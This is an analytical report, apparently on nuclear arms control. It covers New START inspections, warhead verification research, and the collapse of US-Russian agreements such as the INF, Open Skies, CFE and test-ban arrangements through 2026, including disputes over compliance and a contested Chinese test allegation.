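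The calculation assumes that inspectors spend all ten visits on missiles rather than bombers, that every missile is equally likely to be chosen, that the overloaded ones stay overloaded, and that inspectors never miscount. In real inspections, a team chose a base first and could pick only from the missiles there, so a cheat could put the extra warheads on submarines at sea and take them off before the submarines returned. This would have been easier for the United States, which keeps more submarines on patrol than Russia does. But inspectors did not have to choose at random. They could go to a base where satellites had shown unusual activity, which could make cheating easier to catch.

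The risk of detection also deters only a government that has something to lose by being caught. If one side had been caught cheating, the other could have left the treaty and loaded its own stored warheads, so a country that valued the limits on its rival had good reason to comply. A country that no longer cared about limiting its rival could openly exceed its own limits or refuse to admit inspectors.

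### The commission

The two countries took technical questions and complaints to the Bilateral Consultative Commission, which had to meet at least twice a year unless both agreed otherwise. Its *Agreement Number 1* (2012), reached in Geneva, set out how each side would demonstrate the equipment for playing back its telemetry recordings. The commission also dealt with disagreements over impounded equipment and the types of aircraft that inspectors could use. It could change the treaty's Protocol without new ratification, as long as the changes did not affect either side's substantive rights.

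The treaty had many small rules, and without the Bilateral Consultative Commission, either side could have turned a faulty detector or a disputed floor plan into a diplomatic incident. But the commission could not impose an answer to disputes such as Russia's complaint about converted American bombers and submarine launch tubes, and it could not meet once Russia refused to take part.

### Why stored and tactical warheads are harder to check

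New START's verification methods depended on launchers. A missile warhead is ready for use only when it is on a missile, and a missile needs a silo, a truck or a submarine tube, so inspectors knew where to look. Warheads in storage are harder to check because they need only a secure room. Tactical weapons are harder still, because the aircraft and short-range missiles that carry them also carry conventional weapons. Counting the fighter-bombers at an air base gives little indication of how many nuclear bombs, if any, are in its vault.

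Under a treaty that required countries to destroy warheads, inspectors would also need proof that each object was a genuine warhead, because a country could hand over dummies and keep the real weapons. New START avoided this problem by limiting deployed warheads. A country gains nothing by passing off a dummy as real under such a limit, because the dummy uses up part of its allowance. The radiation that could prove a warhead is genuine also carries information about its design, which neither government wants to share.

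In 1989, a Soviet-American group measured a nuclear-armed cruise missile aboard the Soviet cruiser *Slava* in the Black Sea. A gamma-ray detector on the launch tube easily identified uranium and plutonium. Steve Fetter and colleagues published the results in *Science* the next year. The experiment showed that inspectors could recognise a warhead at close range, but that an unrestricted measurement would also reveal information about its materials.

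One solution is to put an "information barrier" between the detector and the inspector. The machine takes the full measurement but displays only whether the object has certain agreed properties. Russia, the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on such systems from 1996 to 2002 in the Trilateral Initiative. Their machines would check whether an object contained plutonium, whether the plutonium was weapons-grade, and whether its mass exceeded an agreed minimum. Both sides must trust the same machine, which is difficult because the host fears that it will leak secrets and the inspector fears that the host has rigged it to give a false pass. In 2007, Britain and Norway began a joint project to build a barrier that both a nuclear and a non-nuclear state could trust, and they rehearsed dismantling a mock weapon.

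A machine of this kind can be fooled even if no one has tampered with it, since a suitable lump of plutonium might pass the test without being a weapon. Other researchers have therefore tried to compare each object with a warhead known to be real. Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a way to do this in *Nature* in 2014 that would reveal nothing about either object. They borrowed from cryptography the idea of a zero-knowledge proof, in which one person convinces another that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

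The method fires neutrons through the object at a bank of detectors. Suppose that 300 neutrons would reach one detector through the genuine warhead. The host secretly loads that detector with 700 counts in advance, so that a matching object brings it to 1,000. The host prepares the other detectors the same way, with different starting numbers. If the object is genuine, every detector ends at about 1,000 and the inspector learns only that the two objects match. A dummy that let 500 neutrons through at that point would produce 1,200. To stop the host from loading false numbers to suit a dummy, the inspector chooses at random which prepared detectors to use on the known warhead and which on the object in question.

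A Princeton group tested the principle in 2016 with arrangements of steel and aluminium cubes, and researchers at MIT have demonstrated a different method that compares the isotopes in two objects. Neither experiment used a warhead, and both methods need a genuine one as a reference. Inspectors might get one by choosing it from a deployed missile, much as they did in a Type One inspection, and keeping it under seal.

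Pavel Podvig, Ryan Snyder and Wilfred Wan argued for a less demanding approach in *Evidence of Absence* (2018). Countries would agree to remove nuclear weapons from certain sites, and inspectors would check only that none were there. This check resembles the neutron test in New START and requires no measurement of an actual warhead. The approach could keep tactical weapons away from the aircraft and missiles that deliver them, but it would not show how many a country owned.

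To check a total, inspectors would also need some assurance that a country had not left warheads out of its declaration. In 1993, Fetter proposed one method, called nuclear archaeology. Neutrons change trace elements in the graphite of a plutonium-producing reactor, so inspectors could estimate from graphite samples how much plutonium the reactor made over its lifetime. But if a country had made 100 tonnes and used four kilograms in each warhead, a 5% error in the estimate could hide enough plutonium for 1,250 undeclared weapons.

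## How the surrounding agreements ended, 2019 to 2026

New START covered only long-range nuclear forces. Other agreements banned shorter-range ground-launched missiles, limited tanks and aircraft in Europe, let governments photograph each other's territory from the air, and committed both countries to dispose of spare plutonium. By the end of 2025, Russia had left all of these agreements, and the United States had left or stopped observing most of them. Both had signed a ban on nuclear testing, but neither had a ratification in force.

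### The precedent of 2002

Russian officials usually begin their account of how these agreements ended with the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. George W. Bush gave notice in December 2001 that the United States would leave the treaty, and the withdrawal took effect six months later. The treaty let either side withdraw if "extraordinary events" had jeopardised that side's "supreme interests". The departing government had to describe those events, but its withdrawal did not depend on anyone agreeing with the description. The INF Treaty and New START contained much the same clause.

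The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty forbade a nationwide defence, and the Bush administration argued that the United States needed defences against missiles from countries such as North Korea and Iran. The administration did not accuse Russia of breaching the treaty.

Putin called the decision a mistake at the time but said it did not threaten Russia's security. By 2018 he was presenting Poseidon, Sarmat and the other new weapons as Russia's answer to it. The United States had by then installed 44 long-range interceptors in Alaska and California, which could have stopped only a tiny part of a Russian attack. His complaint therefore made more sense as a worry about what might follow.

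### The INF Treaty

The 1987 INF Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles, both nuclear and conventional, with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. The two countries destroyed more than 2,600 of them, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Russia exits nuclear treaty with U.S* (2025). The missiles had made both sides nervous because some could reach their targets within about ten minutes.

In 2014 the Obama administration accused Russia of testing a cruise missile banned by the INF Treaty. Washington later identified the missile as the 9M729. The treaty allowed a country to test a missile meant for ships or aircraft from a fixed launcher on land. In 2018 Dan Coats, the director of national intelligence, said Russia had flown the 9M729 well beyond 500 km from a fixed launcher and had then flown the same missile a shorter distance from a truck. Each test looked legal on its own, but together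 they allowed Russia to develop a mobile missile with a forbidden range.

Russia answered that the missile could fly only 480 km. In January 2019 it displayed the launcher and the missile's canister near Moscow. American officials stayed away because seeing a parked missile reveals little about its range. The treaty's inspections could not settle the dispute because they had ended in 2001, as the treaty specified.

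Moscow in turn accused the United States of violating the treaty. The United States had built a missile defence site in Romania, and was building another in Poland, using the Mk-41, a launcher that fires Tomahawk cruise missiles from warships. Firing a Tomahawk from land would have broken the treaty. Washington replied that the land-based sites lacked the equipment and software to do so.

The United States gave six months' notice of its withdrawal from the INF Treaty on 2 February 2019, and Russia suspended its own obligations in response. The treaty ended on 2 August. Sixteen days later, the Pentagon fired a Tomahawk from an Mk-41 launcher mounted on a trailer. The test gave some support to Russia's complaint about the Mk-41 launchers in Romania, but it did not show that those launchers could also fire Tomahawks.

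The evidence favours Washington on the main charge. NATO's members endorsed the US finding in December 2018, including governments that wanted to save the treaty. In October 2025 Ukrainian officials told Reuters that Russia had been firing 9M729s at Ukraine since August and that one had flown more than 1,200 km. Ukraine has an interest in making this claim, but if the report is correct, Russia's stated maximum range of 480 km was false.

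Washington had a further reason to leave the INF Treaty, which did not bind China. Admiral Harry Harris, the US commander in the Pacific, told Congress in 2017 that about 95% of China's missile force would violate the treaty if China were a party. Trump cited both Russia and China when he announced in October 2018 that he would withdraw. Later US deployments in the Pacific are consistent with this concern about China. The US Army first sent Typhon, a truck-mounted launcher for Tomahawk missiles, abroad in 2024, to the Philippines, and used it in exercises in Australia and Japan in 2025. In February 2026 Washington and Manila agreed to increase such deployments, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026).

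Russia had also worried about its neighbours' missiles. In 2007 Russia and the United States invited other countries to accept the INF ban, but no country with a large missile force did.

### The moratorium that followed

After the treaty ended, Putin promised not to deploy intermediate-range missiles in any region until American ones arrived there, and invited the United States to do the same. NATO governments refused because they believed Russia had already deployed such a missile, the 9M729. *Russia Cancels Intermediate-Range Missile Moratorium* (Liang, 2025) reports that Washington had told its allies of four 9M729 battalions and that Russia may since have added a fifth. Because Russia denied that the missile had intermediate range, it could keep those battalions and still say it was observing the moratorium.

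In October 2020 Putin made a more useful offer, to let Western inspectors check that there were no 9M729 missiles in Kaliningrad, Russia's territory between Poland and Lithuania, if Russians could inspect the missile defence sites in Romania and Poland. The inspections would have addressed each side's complaint directly, though only in a few places. The United States and Russia exchanged proposals on missile deployments again in December 2021 and January 2022. The United States was willing to talk, but broke off the wider talks when Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

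On 4 August 2025 Russia's foreign ministry announced that the conditions for the moratorium had "vanished", according to TASS's *Russia no longer considers itself bound by moratorium*. The ministry cited Typhon and a new American missile, the PrSM, which had flown more than 499 km in a 2021 test. The US Army fires the PrSM from HIMARS, a launcher it uses mainly for shorter-range rockets. The ministry said that under the INF Treaty, a single such test would have made every HIMARS launcher illegal.

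Russia had fired a new intermediate-range missile, Oreshnik, at Ukraine in November 2024, and Putin had announced its serial production three days before the moratorium ended, so Russia was not reacting to American missiles alone.

### Open Skies

The Open Skies Treaty, in force from 2002, let its 34 members fly unarmed aircraft over one another's territory at 72 hours' notice and share the photographs. The United States accused Russia of limiting flights over Kaliningrad to 500 km, barring flights near its border with two breakaway regions of Georgia, and refusing to allow a flight above a military exercise in 2019.

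Russia gave an explanation for each. It said a long, zigzagging Polish flight in 2014 had disrupted civil aviation over Kaliningrad. It also cited a treaty rule against flying within 10 km of a non-member's border. That rule applied only if the two regions were independent states, as Russia claimed. Russia in turn complained about American limits on flights over Alaska and Hawaii, some of which Washington had imposed in retaliation.

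These restrictions were real but covered small areas, and in February 2020 Russia allowed a flight of slightly more than 500 km over Kaliningrad. Trump gave notice anyway that May, and the United States left on 22 November. Russia then asked the remaining members to promise in writing that they would not pass photographs to Washington. They did not give the assurances Russia wanted, the Biden administration declined to rejoin, and Russia left on 18 December 2021.

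The United States lost little intelligence when its Open Skies flights ended, because its satellites took sharper pictures than the treaty's cameras, which could show nothing smaller than about 30 cm. Commercial satellites could nearly match that resolution, and they photographed the Russian build-up around Ukraine in the winter of 2021–22. Allies without their own satellites lost more, because the treaty had let them choose flight routes and use the pictures as evidence that all members accepted.

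### Conventional forces in Europe

The 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) limited tanks, armoured vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters between the Atlantic and the Urals. Its members destroyed more than 50,000 pieces of equipment. But the treaty set its ceilings for two blocs, NATO and the Warsaw Pact. By 1999 the Warsaw Pact had dissolved and some of its former members were joining NATO.

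That year the parties agreed on a revised version with national ceilings. NATO members refused to ratify it until Russia withdrew its troops from Georgia and Moldova, as it had promised at the same summit. Russia denied any link between the promise and ratification. It also objected that the Baltic states, which joined NATO in 2004, were outside the treaty.

Putin suspended Russia's participation in the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe in December 2007, although the treaty had no clause permitting suspension. NATO members kept sending Russia their data until 2011, hoping it would resume participation. Russia formally withdrew on 7 November 2023, citing NATO's enlargement. By then it had not admitted an inspector or supplied treaty data for almost 16 years. NATO members responded to the withdrawal by suspending the treaty themselves.

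Most of the damage therefore dates from 2007. Legal membership without data or inspections did not protect Ukraine and its neighbours in 2014 or 2022.

### Plutonium

In 2000, Russia and the United States each agreed to dispose of 34 tonnes of weapons-grade plutonium. The combined 68 tonnes would be enough for 17,000 warheads at four kilograms each. Under a revised plan from 2010, both countries would turn the plutonium into fuel and irradiate it in reactors, making it much harder to use in a bomb.

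The American fuel plant, in South Carolina, ran years late and billions of dollars over budget. In 2016 the Obama administration proposed to dilute the plutonium with another material and bury it in New Mexico. Russia objected that someone could dig it up and purify it. The agreement required Russia's consent to a change of method.

On this point Moscow had the better legal case. But when Putin suspended the agreement in October 2016, he set conditions unrelated to plutonium. The United States was to lift its sanctions, pay compensation for them, and reduce its forces in the newer NATO countries. Washington cancelled the plant in 2018, and Putin signed a law formally ending Russia's participation in October 2025. Neither country had disposed of much of its 34 tonnes under the agreement, so its end mainly removed a chance to make future reductions hard to reverse.

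### Russia and the test ban

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions. It takes effect only when 44 named countries have all ratified it, and nine have not, including the United States and China. The US Senate rejected it 51 to 48 in 1999, partly over doubts that anyone could verify compliance. Russia ratified it in 2000.

In November 2023 Putin revoked Russia's ratification of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty to put Russia on an equal footing with the United States, according to *China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026), a study by the Berlin think tank SWP. He alleged no breach, and the treaty has no procedure for revoking ratification. Russia remained a signatory, kept its monitoring stations running and said it would test only if the United States did. Kommersant reported in September 2026 that Russia blames the United States for the treaty's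 failure to enter into force. That is partly fair, but even if the US Senate approved the treaty, it would still need ratification by China, India, Pakistan and North Korea.

Though the nuclear test ban is not in force, the United States has not announced a nuclear explosion since 1992, and China has not announced one since 1996. On 30 October 2025 Trump wrote that he had ordered the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with others. The order was hard to interpret because, as *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein, 2025) points out, the Department of Energy is responsible for testing warheads and already tests them in many ways without a nuclear explosion. The energy secretary, Chris Wright, soon played down the idea of explosive tests. Russia's defence minister, Andrei Belousov, nevertheless proposed preparing the Arctic test site at Novaya Zemlya.

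Thomas DiNanno gave the administration's explanation on 6 February 2026, saying Trump had meant secret tests by Russia and China. American reports had for years accused Russia of very small nuclear explosions, but DiNanno's speech gave no date or measurement for any of them. He said China had set off a nuclear explosion on 22 June 2020 and had hidden it by "decoupling".

Both governments deny testing, according to *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (Lederer, 2026). China's foreign ministry called the accusation a pretext for American tests.

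### What the instruments recorded

Decoupling means exploding a device in a large underground cavity. Much of the blast's force goes into compressing the air and gas in the cavity instead of shaking the rock directly, so distant seismometers record a weaker signal. The largest reduction on record, in a salt dome, made an explosion look 70 times smaller. In hard rock the factor would be about 20 to 40, according to a 2012 National Academies report described in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026).

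On 17 February, Christopher Yeaw, a State Department official, released the main evidence, which was a magnitude 2.75 tremor recorded at a station in Kazakhstan. He said there was "very little possibility" that it was anything but an explosion.

The CTBTO, which runs the treaty's monitoring network, was more cautious. It confirmed two very small events, 12 seconds apart, but could not identify their cause (CTBTO, 2026). Its network can reliably identify nuclear explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, and both events were far below that level. Eleven days before that confirmation, its head, Robert Floyd, had said the network had found nothing consistent with a nuclear test. The two statements are compatible because a faint signal of unknown origin lacks the recognisable features of a test.

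*Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (Osugi, 2026) reports that NORSAR, a Norwegian foundation that monitors for nuclear explosions, estimated the event's size at 3 to 15 tonnes. NORSAR found strong compressional waves compared with shear waves. Explosions tend to produce this pattern because they push outward in all directions, whereas earthquakes tend to produce more shear because the two sides of a fault slide past each other. But a small earthquake can look the same when only one good station records it, and NORSAR could neither confirm nor refute the allegation.

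If China muffled an explosion in rock, NORSAR's estimate implies a true yield of 60 to 600 tonnes. SWP used the American estimate of 10 tonnes to calculate a yield of 200 to 400 tonnes, and argued that a yield that large strongly suggests a nuclear device. This reasoning is close to circular, because the large yield depends on assuming that China was hiding a blast. Without that assumption, about ten tonnes of conventional explosive or a minor earthquake would fit the same reading.

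SWP also suggested that the second signal came from the cavity collapsing. The CTBTO's published coordinates are hard to reconcile with this, because they place the two events about 60 km apart and both more than 100 km from the test site. However, locations based on such weak signals may be badly wrong.

Two other searches found no test. Rodgers and Bermudez, in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, compared images of one tunnel area from March and June 2020 and saw no significant change, but Lop Nur is large and tunnels can hide activity from satellites. Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, searched the network's recordings for faint signals that resembled known events nearby. He found 30 small events over three days, 20 of them between 6 a.m. and 3 p.m., which suggested mining and other industry. His method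 works best near a past event that can serve as a template, so he may have missed a test. Analysts had also not reviewed the results, so some of the 30 events may have been noise.

The public evidence therefore does not prove the charge. The US government may hold better intelligence, but its April 2025 compliance report did not mention Chinese tests of this kind, according to TWZ's *China Secretly Testing Nuclear Weapons And Covering Its Tracks, U.S. Alleges*. Nobody has reported a leak of radioactive gas, which would be far stronger evidence than a tremor.

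If the treaty were in force, the United States could ask for an international inspection near the source. In November 2026, while about 250 experts from more than 60 countries practised such an inspection in Namibia, Floyd told Kommersant that he was alarmed when states allowed for a return to testing. Washington is trying other methods. It has set off conventional explosives in a tunnel to learn what a decoupled test looks like (Trevithick, 2026, *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*), and it has proposed that China and the United States visit each other's nuclear sites.

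It is still unclear whether the United States will resume nuclear testing. The Washington Times (2026) reported in March 2026 that it was preparing to, while DiNanno told Salem (2026) in *State Department arms control head*, "We're still assessing." The United States would probably gain less from renewed testing than its rivals. SWP counts 1,054 past American tests, 715 Soviet and only 45 Chinese, so China has the most to learn from new explosions.

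### How far the cases follow one pattern

| Agreement | Who stopped first | Complaint | The other side's response | Third country's weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile defence (ABM) | United States, 2002 | No breach alleged | Russia abandoned START II | North Korea, Iran |
| INF | United States, 2019 | Russia's 9M729 | Russia suspended, then offered a moratorium | China |
| Open Skies | United States, 2020 | Limits on flights | Russia left in 2021 | None |
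| Conventional forces | Russia, 2007 | NATO's enlargement and refusal to ratify the revision | NATO stopped sharing data in 2011 and suspended in 2023 | None |
| Plutonium | Russia, 2016 | American change of method | United States cancelled its fuel plant | None |
| Test-ban ratification | Russia, 2023 | United States had never ratified | No matching step; Trump's testing order came in 2025 | None |

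Only the INF Treaty's end involved a disputed breach, a reciprocal exit and a third country's missiles as a motive. Reciprocal exits were the most common of these features, because once one side stopped, the other usually saw no reason to remain bound alone. Marco Rubio made the same argument about New START, which Russia had suspended in 2023, saying the alternative was for the United States "to bind itself unilaterally" (quoted in NIPP, 2026).

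Third countries were a factor in the end of fewer agreements, but these were the ones that limited missiles and missile defences. A ban between two countries puts both at a growing disadvantage as other countries acquire the banned weapon, even if neither member cheats.

### Rival explanations

DiNanno blames Russian violations for the American exits from both INF and Open Skies. This explains the INF exit well but the Open Skies exit much less well, since the breaches there were small and partly negotiable. It cannot explain the ABM exit or the plutonium dispute. A serious violation also does not have to end a treaty. In the 1980s the Reagan administration found that a Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk violated the ABM Treaty. The United States stayed in, and in 1989 the Soviet government admitted the breach and agreed to dismantle the radar.

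Critics put more weight on American dislike of constraints. FAS's *The State Department's Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game*, written around the time of the Open Skies exit, accused the Trump administration of dismantling the remaining American commitments while offering little evidence against other countries. The United States left the ABM, INF and Open Skies treaties under Republican presidents, and John Bolton, a longstanding opponent of such treaties, held senior posts during the first two withdrawals. But the Obama administration was the first to accuse Russia of violating the INF Treaty, and it spent more than two years trying to bring Russia back into compliance. Russia was also the first to stop observing the agreements on conventional forces and plutonium.

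Changing technology made several treaties harder to apply. The same launcher could hold an interceptor or a cruise missile, a test of a naval missile could help develop a land-based one, and commercial satellites reduced the value of observation flights. Governments can update definitions, though. In 1999 they rewrote the CFE Treaty because its division of countries into two blocs no longer made sense. The revision failed because Russian troops remained in Georgia and Moldova.

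Bad relations explain why so many disputes stayed unresolved. Putin's demand that sanctions end in return for disposing of plutonium is hard to explain any other way. But arms control did not always follow the state of relations. Bush withdrew from the ABM Treaty when relations with Moscow were unusually warm, and New START inspections continued at the full rate for years after Russia annexed Crimea.

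The difference may be that in 2014 both militaries still wanted to limit and count each other's long-range warheads, while by 2019 neither side had much reason to make the concessions that could have saved the INF Treaty. By then the United States wanted intermediate-range missiles for Asia, and Russia already had one that it denied having.

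## How inspections and data exchange stopped, 2020 to 2023

New START's verification system shut down in two stages. The pandemic halted inspections in March 2020, and they never resumed. The two governments kept exchanging data and notices for almost three years after that, until Russia suspended its participation in February 2023 and the United States began withholding its data in response. Both said throughout that they would stay within the numerical limits.

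### A pause that outlasted the pandemic

Russia and the United States agreed to pause inspections in March 2020, and the total since 2011 stayed at 328. They kept exchanging notifications at nearly the same rate. *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (2023), an account in the *American Journal of International Law*, gives a total of 25,449 notifications by 1 February 2023, up from 19,852 in spring 2020, an average of more than five a day.

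The data exchange continued at first after Russia invaded Ukraine. Schneider noted in *Trust Without Verification* (2022) that the State Department had certified early in 2022 that Russia was complying with the treaty. On 1 March, a few days after Russian troops crossed the border, the two countries exchanged their six-monthly data on schedule. In *U.S., Russia Adhering to New Start Despite War*, Bugos (2022) reported that Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists called this "nothing short of amazing".

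The United States decided in June 2022 not to renew the pause, and on 8 August it told Russia that it intended to carry out an inspection. Within a day Russia announced that it was exempting all its sites from inspection. It relied on a clause in the treaty's Protocol that allows temporary exemptions "in exceptional cases, and for purposes not inconsistent with the Treaty", as quoted in DFNC's *Temporary Measures*. Washington replied that the clause was meant for particular problems at particular sites, and that Russia had named none. This is the more natural reading, since a country that could exempt every site at once and indefinitely would not have to accept inspections.

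One of the two reasons Russia gave for the exemption was the pandemic. The Russian statement, which The Atlas News translated, cited more than 120,000 new American cases a day. That was a weak argument by August 2022, when both sides could have tested and isolated a small team of inspectors.

The other reason was unequal access. After the invasion, Western countries closed their airspace to Russian aircraft, and Russia said this and visa restrictions made it impossible for its inspectors to reach the United States. State Department spokesman Ned Price answered that the sanctions "don't prevent Russian inspectors from conducting treaty inspections", as the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Conditions Talks on New START Inspections* reported. Russia could have tested this claim by announcing an inspection, but it had not announced one since 25 February 2020, according to the State Department's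 *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023).

The US National Intelligence Council judged that Russia had probably blocked inspections mainly out of frustration with American help for Ukraine. Its memo, *Nuclear Arms Control Takes Back Seat to the War in Ukraine* (2022), was written four days after the exemption and declassified in 2024. The Council thought Moscow was using the practical obstacles to stall, but it also listed real Russian uncertainty about getting inspectors to the United States among the probable causes. It did not expect Russia to leave the treaty, which it thought Moscow still valued for constraining American forces.

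### The cancelled meeting and the American finding

The two sides had arranged to meet in Cairo in late November 2022 in the Bilateral Consultative Commission, the treaty's forum for problems such as the access dispute. On 28 November Moscow told Washington that it was postponing the session, as Bugos (2022) reported in *Russia Delays Meeting on New START*. The Russian foreign ministry's spokeswoman, Maria Zakharova, blamed the "extremely negative situation" in relations, for which she held Washington responsible. The treaty required the commission to meet within 45 days of the date requested, but Russia refused to set a new date.

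In its annual report to Congress at the end of January 2023, the State Department found that Russia had broken the treaty by refusing inspections and failing to convene the commission in time. Russia could have corrected both violations within weeks. On 8 February its foreign ministry rejected the finding, accused the United States of waging "total hybrid war", and declared its "unwavering commitment" to New START.

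Putin announced the suspension 13 days later, in his annual address to parliament. Both houses approved it the next day. Russia formally notified the United States on 28 February and stopped sending treaty data and notifications that day. It also turned down an American request in March for an emergency session of the commission.

The suspension only confirmed the existing halt to inspections, as Kacprzyk (2023) observed in *Russia Suspends the New START Treaty*. The greater loss was the exchange of data and notifications, which had continued through a full year of war in Ukraine.

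Putin stressed that Russia was not withdrawing from the treaty, which either country could leave on three months' notice. Withdrawal would also have released the United States from the limits and let it deploy its stored warheads. By suspending its participation instead, Russia kept American inspectors out and could still hope that the United States would stay within the limits. In 2007 Putin had similarly suspended Russia's participation in the treaty on conventional forces in Europe, and NATO members had continued sending Russia their data for four years.

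Moscow said it could reverse the suspension if Washington showed "political will" and worked for a general de-escalation, according to Interfax's *Decision to suspend New START could be reversible*. A week later, Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov said the suspension would last at least until the United States was ready to give up its hostile policy, above all over Ukraine, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) reported. That condition did not concern how either side was carrying out New START, so no American concession on visas or flights could have met it.

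### Was the suspension legal?

New START had a withdrawal clause but no suspension clause. When a treaty doesn't address a question, governments turn to the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. Russia is a party to the Convention. The United States has never ratified it but accepts many of its rules as customary law.

Under the Convention, the parties to a treaty can agree to suspend it. One party can also suspend it alone in a few situations, and Russia's foreign ministry claimed two of them applied. It said the United States was in "material breach" of New START and the war had brought a "fundamental change of circumstances".

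A breach is material under Article 60 of the Convention if it violates a provision essential to the treaty's purpose. Russia's main candidate for such a breach was the American method of removing bombers and submarine launch tubes from the count. This would have been a serious argument if the United States really had been about 100 launchers and bombers over the limit. But Russia had known of the conversions for years and still extended the treaty in 2021. Under Article 45, a state can lose the right to invoke a breach by accepting the situation. The National Intelligence Council also judged in its memo that Moscow did not care enough about any of its complaints over American implementation to use the halt in inspections to win concessions on them.

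Russia's other claim, that circumstances have changed, must meet a stricter test. Under Article 62, a change counts only if the parties did not foresee it, the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms their remaining obligations. A state cannot rely on a change caused by its own breach of an obligation to the other party.

The foreign ministry argued that Washington was openly seeking Russia's "strategic defeat" and that this contradicted the principles in New START's preamble. Putin added that Russia could not let Americans into its nuclear bases while NATO was pursuing that goal. Ukrainian drones had struck the bomber base at Engels in December 2022, and he accused Western specialists of helping. A government at war has an understandable reason to keep its enemy's main supplier away from a base under attack, and this might have justified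 delaying inspections at Engels. It does not explain why Russia had to stop reporting how many warheads were on its submarines, which was no harder in 2023 than in 2011. Russia had also started the war, and by invading Ukraine it had violated the UN Charter's ban on the use of force, an obligation it owed to every member state, including the United States.

The foreign ministry also argued that any discussion of New START's future should count British and French nuclear forces together with American ones. According to TASS, it cited a joint statement in which NATO members had backed the American position on the treaty. This was a reasonable demand for the next negotiation, since Britain and France are American allies with missiles that can reach Russia. But it was a poor legal ground for suspending the existing treaty, because the two countries had roughly 500 warheads between them when Russia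 signed it and about the same number in 2023.

The United States told Russia in a diplomatic note on 14 March 2023 that the suspension was "legally invalid" and that Russia remained bound by every provision. It denied having breached the treaty and said it was ready to receive Russian inspectors. Russia's timing was also open to criticism, because under the Vienna Convention a state should give its reasons and normally wait at least three months before acting, but Russia stopped sending data on the day it gave formal notice.

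Washington had the stronger argument, though it has also used the doctrine Russia relied on. In December 2023 the United States suspended its obligations under the treaty on conventional forces in Europe, citing Russia's withdrawal from that treaty and the war in Ukraine as a "fundamental change of circumstances", according to the U.S. State Department's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025). But Russia had already left that treaty, and the United States had not started the war. No court had the power to rule on either country's claim, so each government acted on its own view of the law.

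### The American countermeasures

Because the United States regarded the treaty as still in force, it needed a legal basis for withholding anything itself, and it chose countermeasures. International law lets a state stop performing an obligation to press another state to resume its own, as long as the response is proportionate and reversible. The United States took four such steps and told Russia about them in advance.

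The United States took its first countermeasure on 30 March 2023, when the six-monthly data were due. After confirming that Russia would not send its update, it withheld its own. On 15 May it still published its three overall totals for transparency, but not the much larger database behind them.

The other three measures followed on 1 June. The United States stopped sending notices about the movement and status of its missiles and launchers. It revoked the visas of Russian inspectors and the standing clearance for their aircraft. It also withheld the flight data that a missile radios back during a test. Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, said the measures would ensure that Russia did not benefit from a treaty it refused to observe.

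Two of the four steps had almost no effect on Russia. Russia had not tried to inspect an American base for more than three years, and the treaty required an exchange of test data only after both sides had agreed on the number of launches, which they could not do while Russia refused to meet. Losing the database and the daily notices was more serious, because Russia could no longer use them to track individual American missiles and launchers.

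These measures did not bring Russia back. The Arms Control Association's *Russia to Consider U.S. Arms Control Proposal* quotes an American official as saying that Moscow had already "refused to change their current course" in talks in late May. The measures denied Russia a one-sided advantage but left both governments planning with less information about each other.

### What survived

The United States took no countermeasures affecting the central limits and said it remained in full compliance with them. Russia promised to observe the limits until the treaty expired, and repeated the pledge at a Non-Proliferation Treaty meeting in July 2023 and to American officials in December 2024. Under Russia's reading of the law, this promise was voluntary. The Arms Control Association reported that in January 2024 Ryabkov made it conditional on the United States avoiding further "destabilizing steps".

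Launch notices continued because they had a separate legal basis. Under a 1988 agreement, each country gives the other at least 24 hours' notice of an ICBM or SLBM test, including the planned date, the launch area and the expected impact area. Both said they would continue to do so. The United States also kept sending notice of major bomber exercises under a 1989 agreement. These notices reduce the danger that one side will mistake a test or an exercise for an attack, but they don't include the number of warheads either country has deployed.

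### What Washington said about Russian warheads

The Senate had required the State Department to report every year on whether Russia was complying with New START. From January 2023 onwards, the department said it could not certify Russia's compliance. Its wording on the limit of 1,550 deployed warheads changed each year. The Congressional Research Service's *Russia's Nuclear Weapons* (2026) gives the latest judgement.

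| Year assessed | State Department's words on Russia and the warhead limit | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | "likely under the New START warhead limit at the end of 2022" | Federation of American Scientists |
| 2023 | "likely did not exceed the New START Treaty's deployed warhead limit" | Arms Control Association |
| 2024 | "may have exceeded the deployed warhead limit by a small number" during parts of the year | State Department |
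| 2025 | "likely exceeded" the limit "toward the end of 2025" | Congressional Research Service |

For 2024 and 2025 the department also assessed "with high confidence" that Russia had not engaged in "any large-scale activity above the Treaty limits", but it was unsure whether Russia had exceeded them by a small amount. It did not find in any of the four years that Russia's noncompliance threatened American national security.

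The department uses "violation" when it determines that conduct breaches a legal obligation, and "compliance concern" when the facts or the law remain uncertain. It found that Russia had violated the rules on inspections, data, notifications and meetings, but for 2024 it called the warhead question only a "serious compliance concern".

Part of the concern was how close Russia was to the treaty's limit of 1,550 deployed warheads. It had declared 1,549 in September 2022, so one more missile with two warheads would have put it over. Ordinary maintenance can change the total by much more. The Congressional Research Service credits Russia with 192 missiles on 12 submarines, or 16 on each. If every missile carried four warheads, one submarine returning from a long overhaul would add 64 to the count. Russia could have offset this by removing warheads elsewhere, and under the treaty it would have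 reported both changes.

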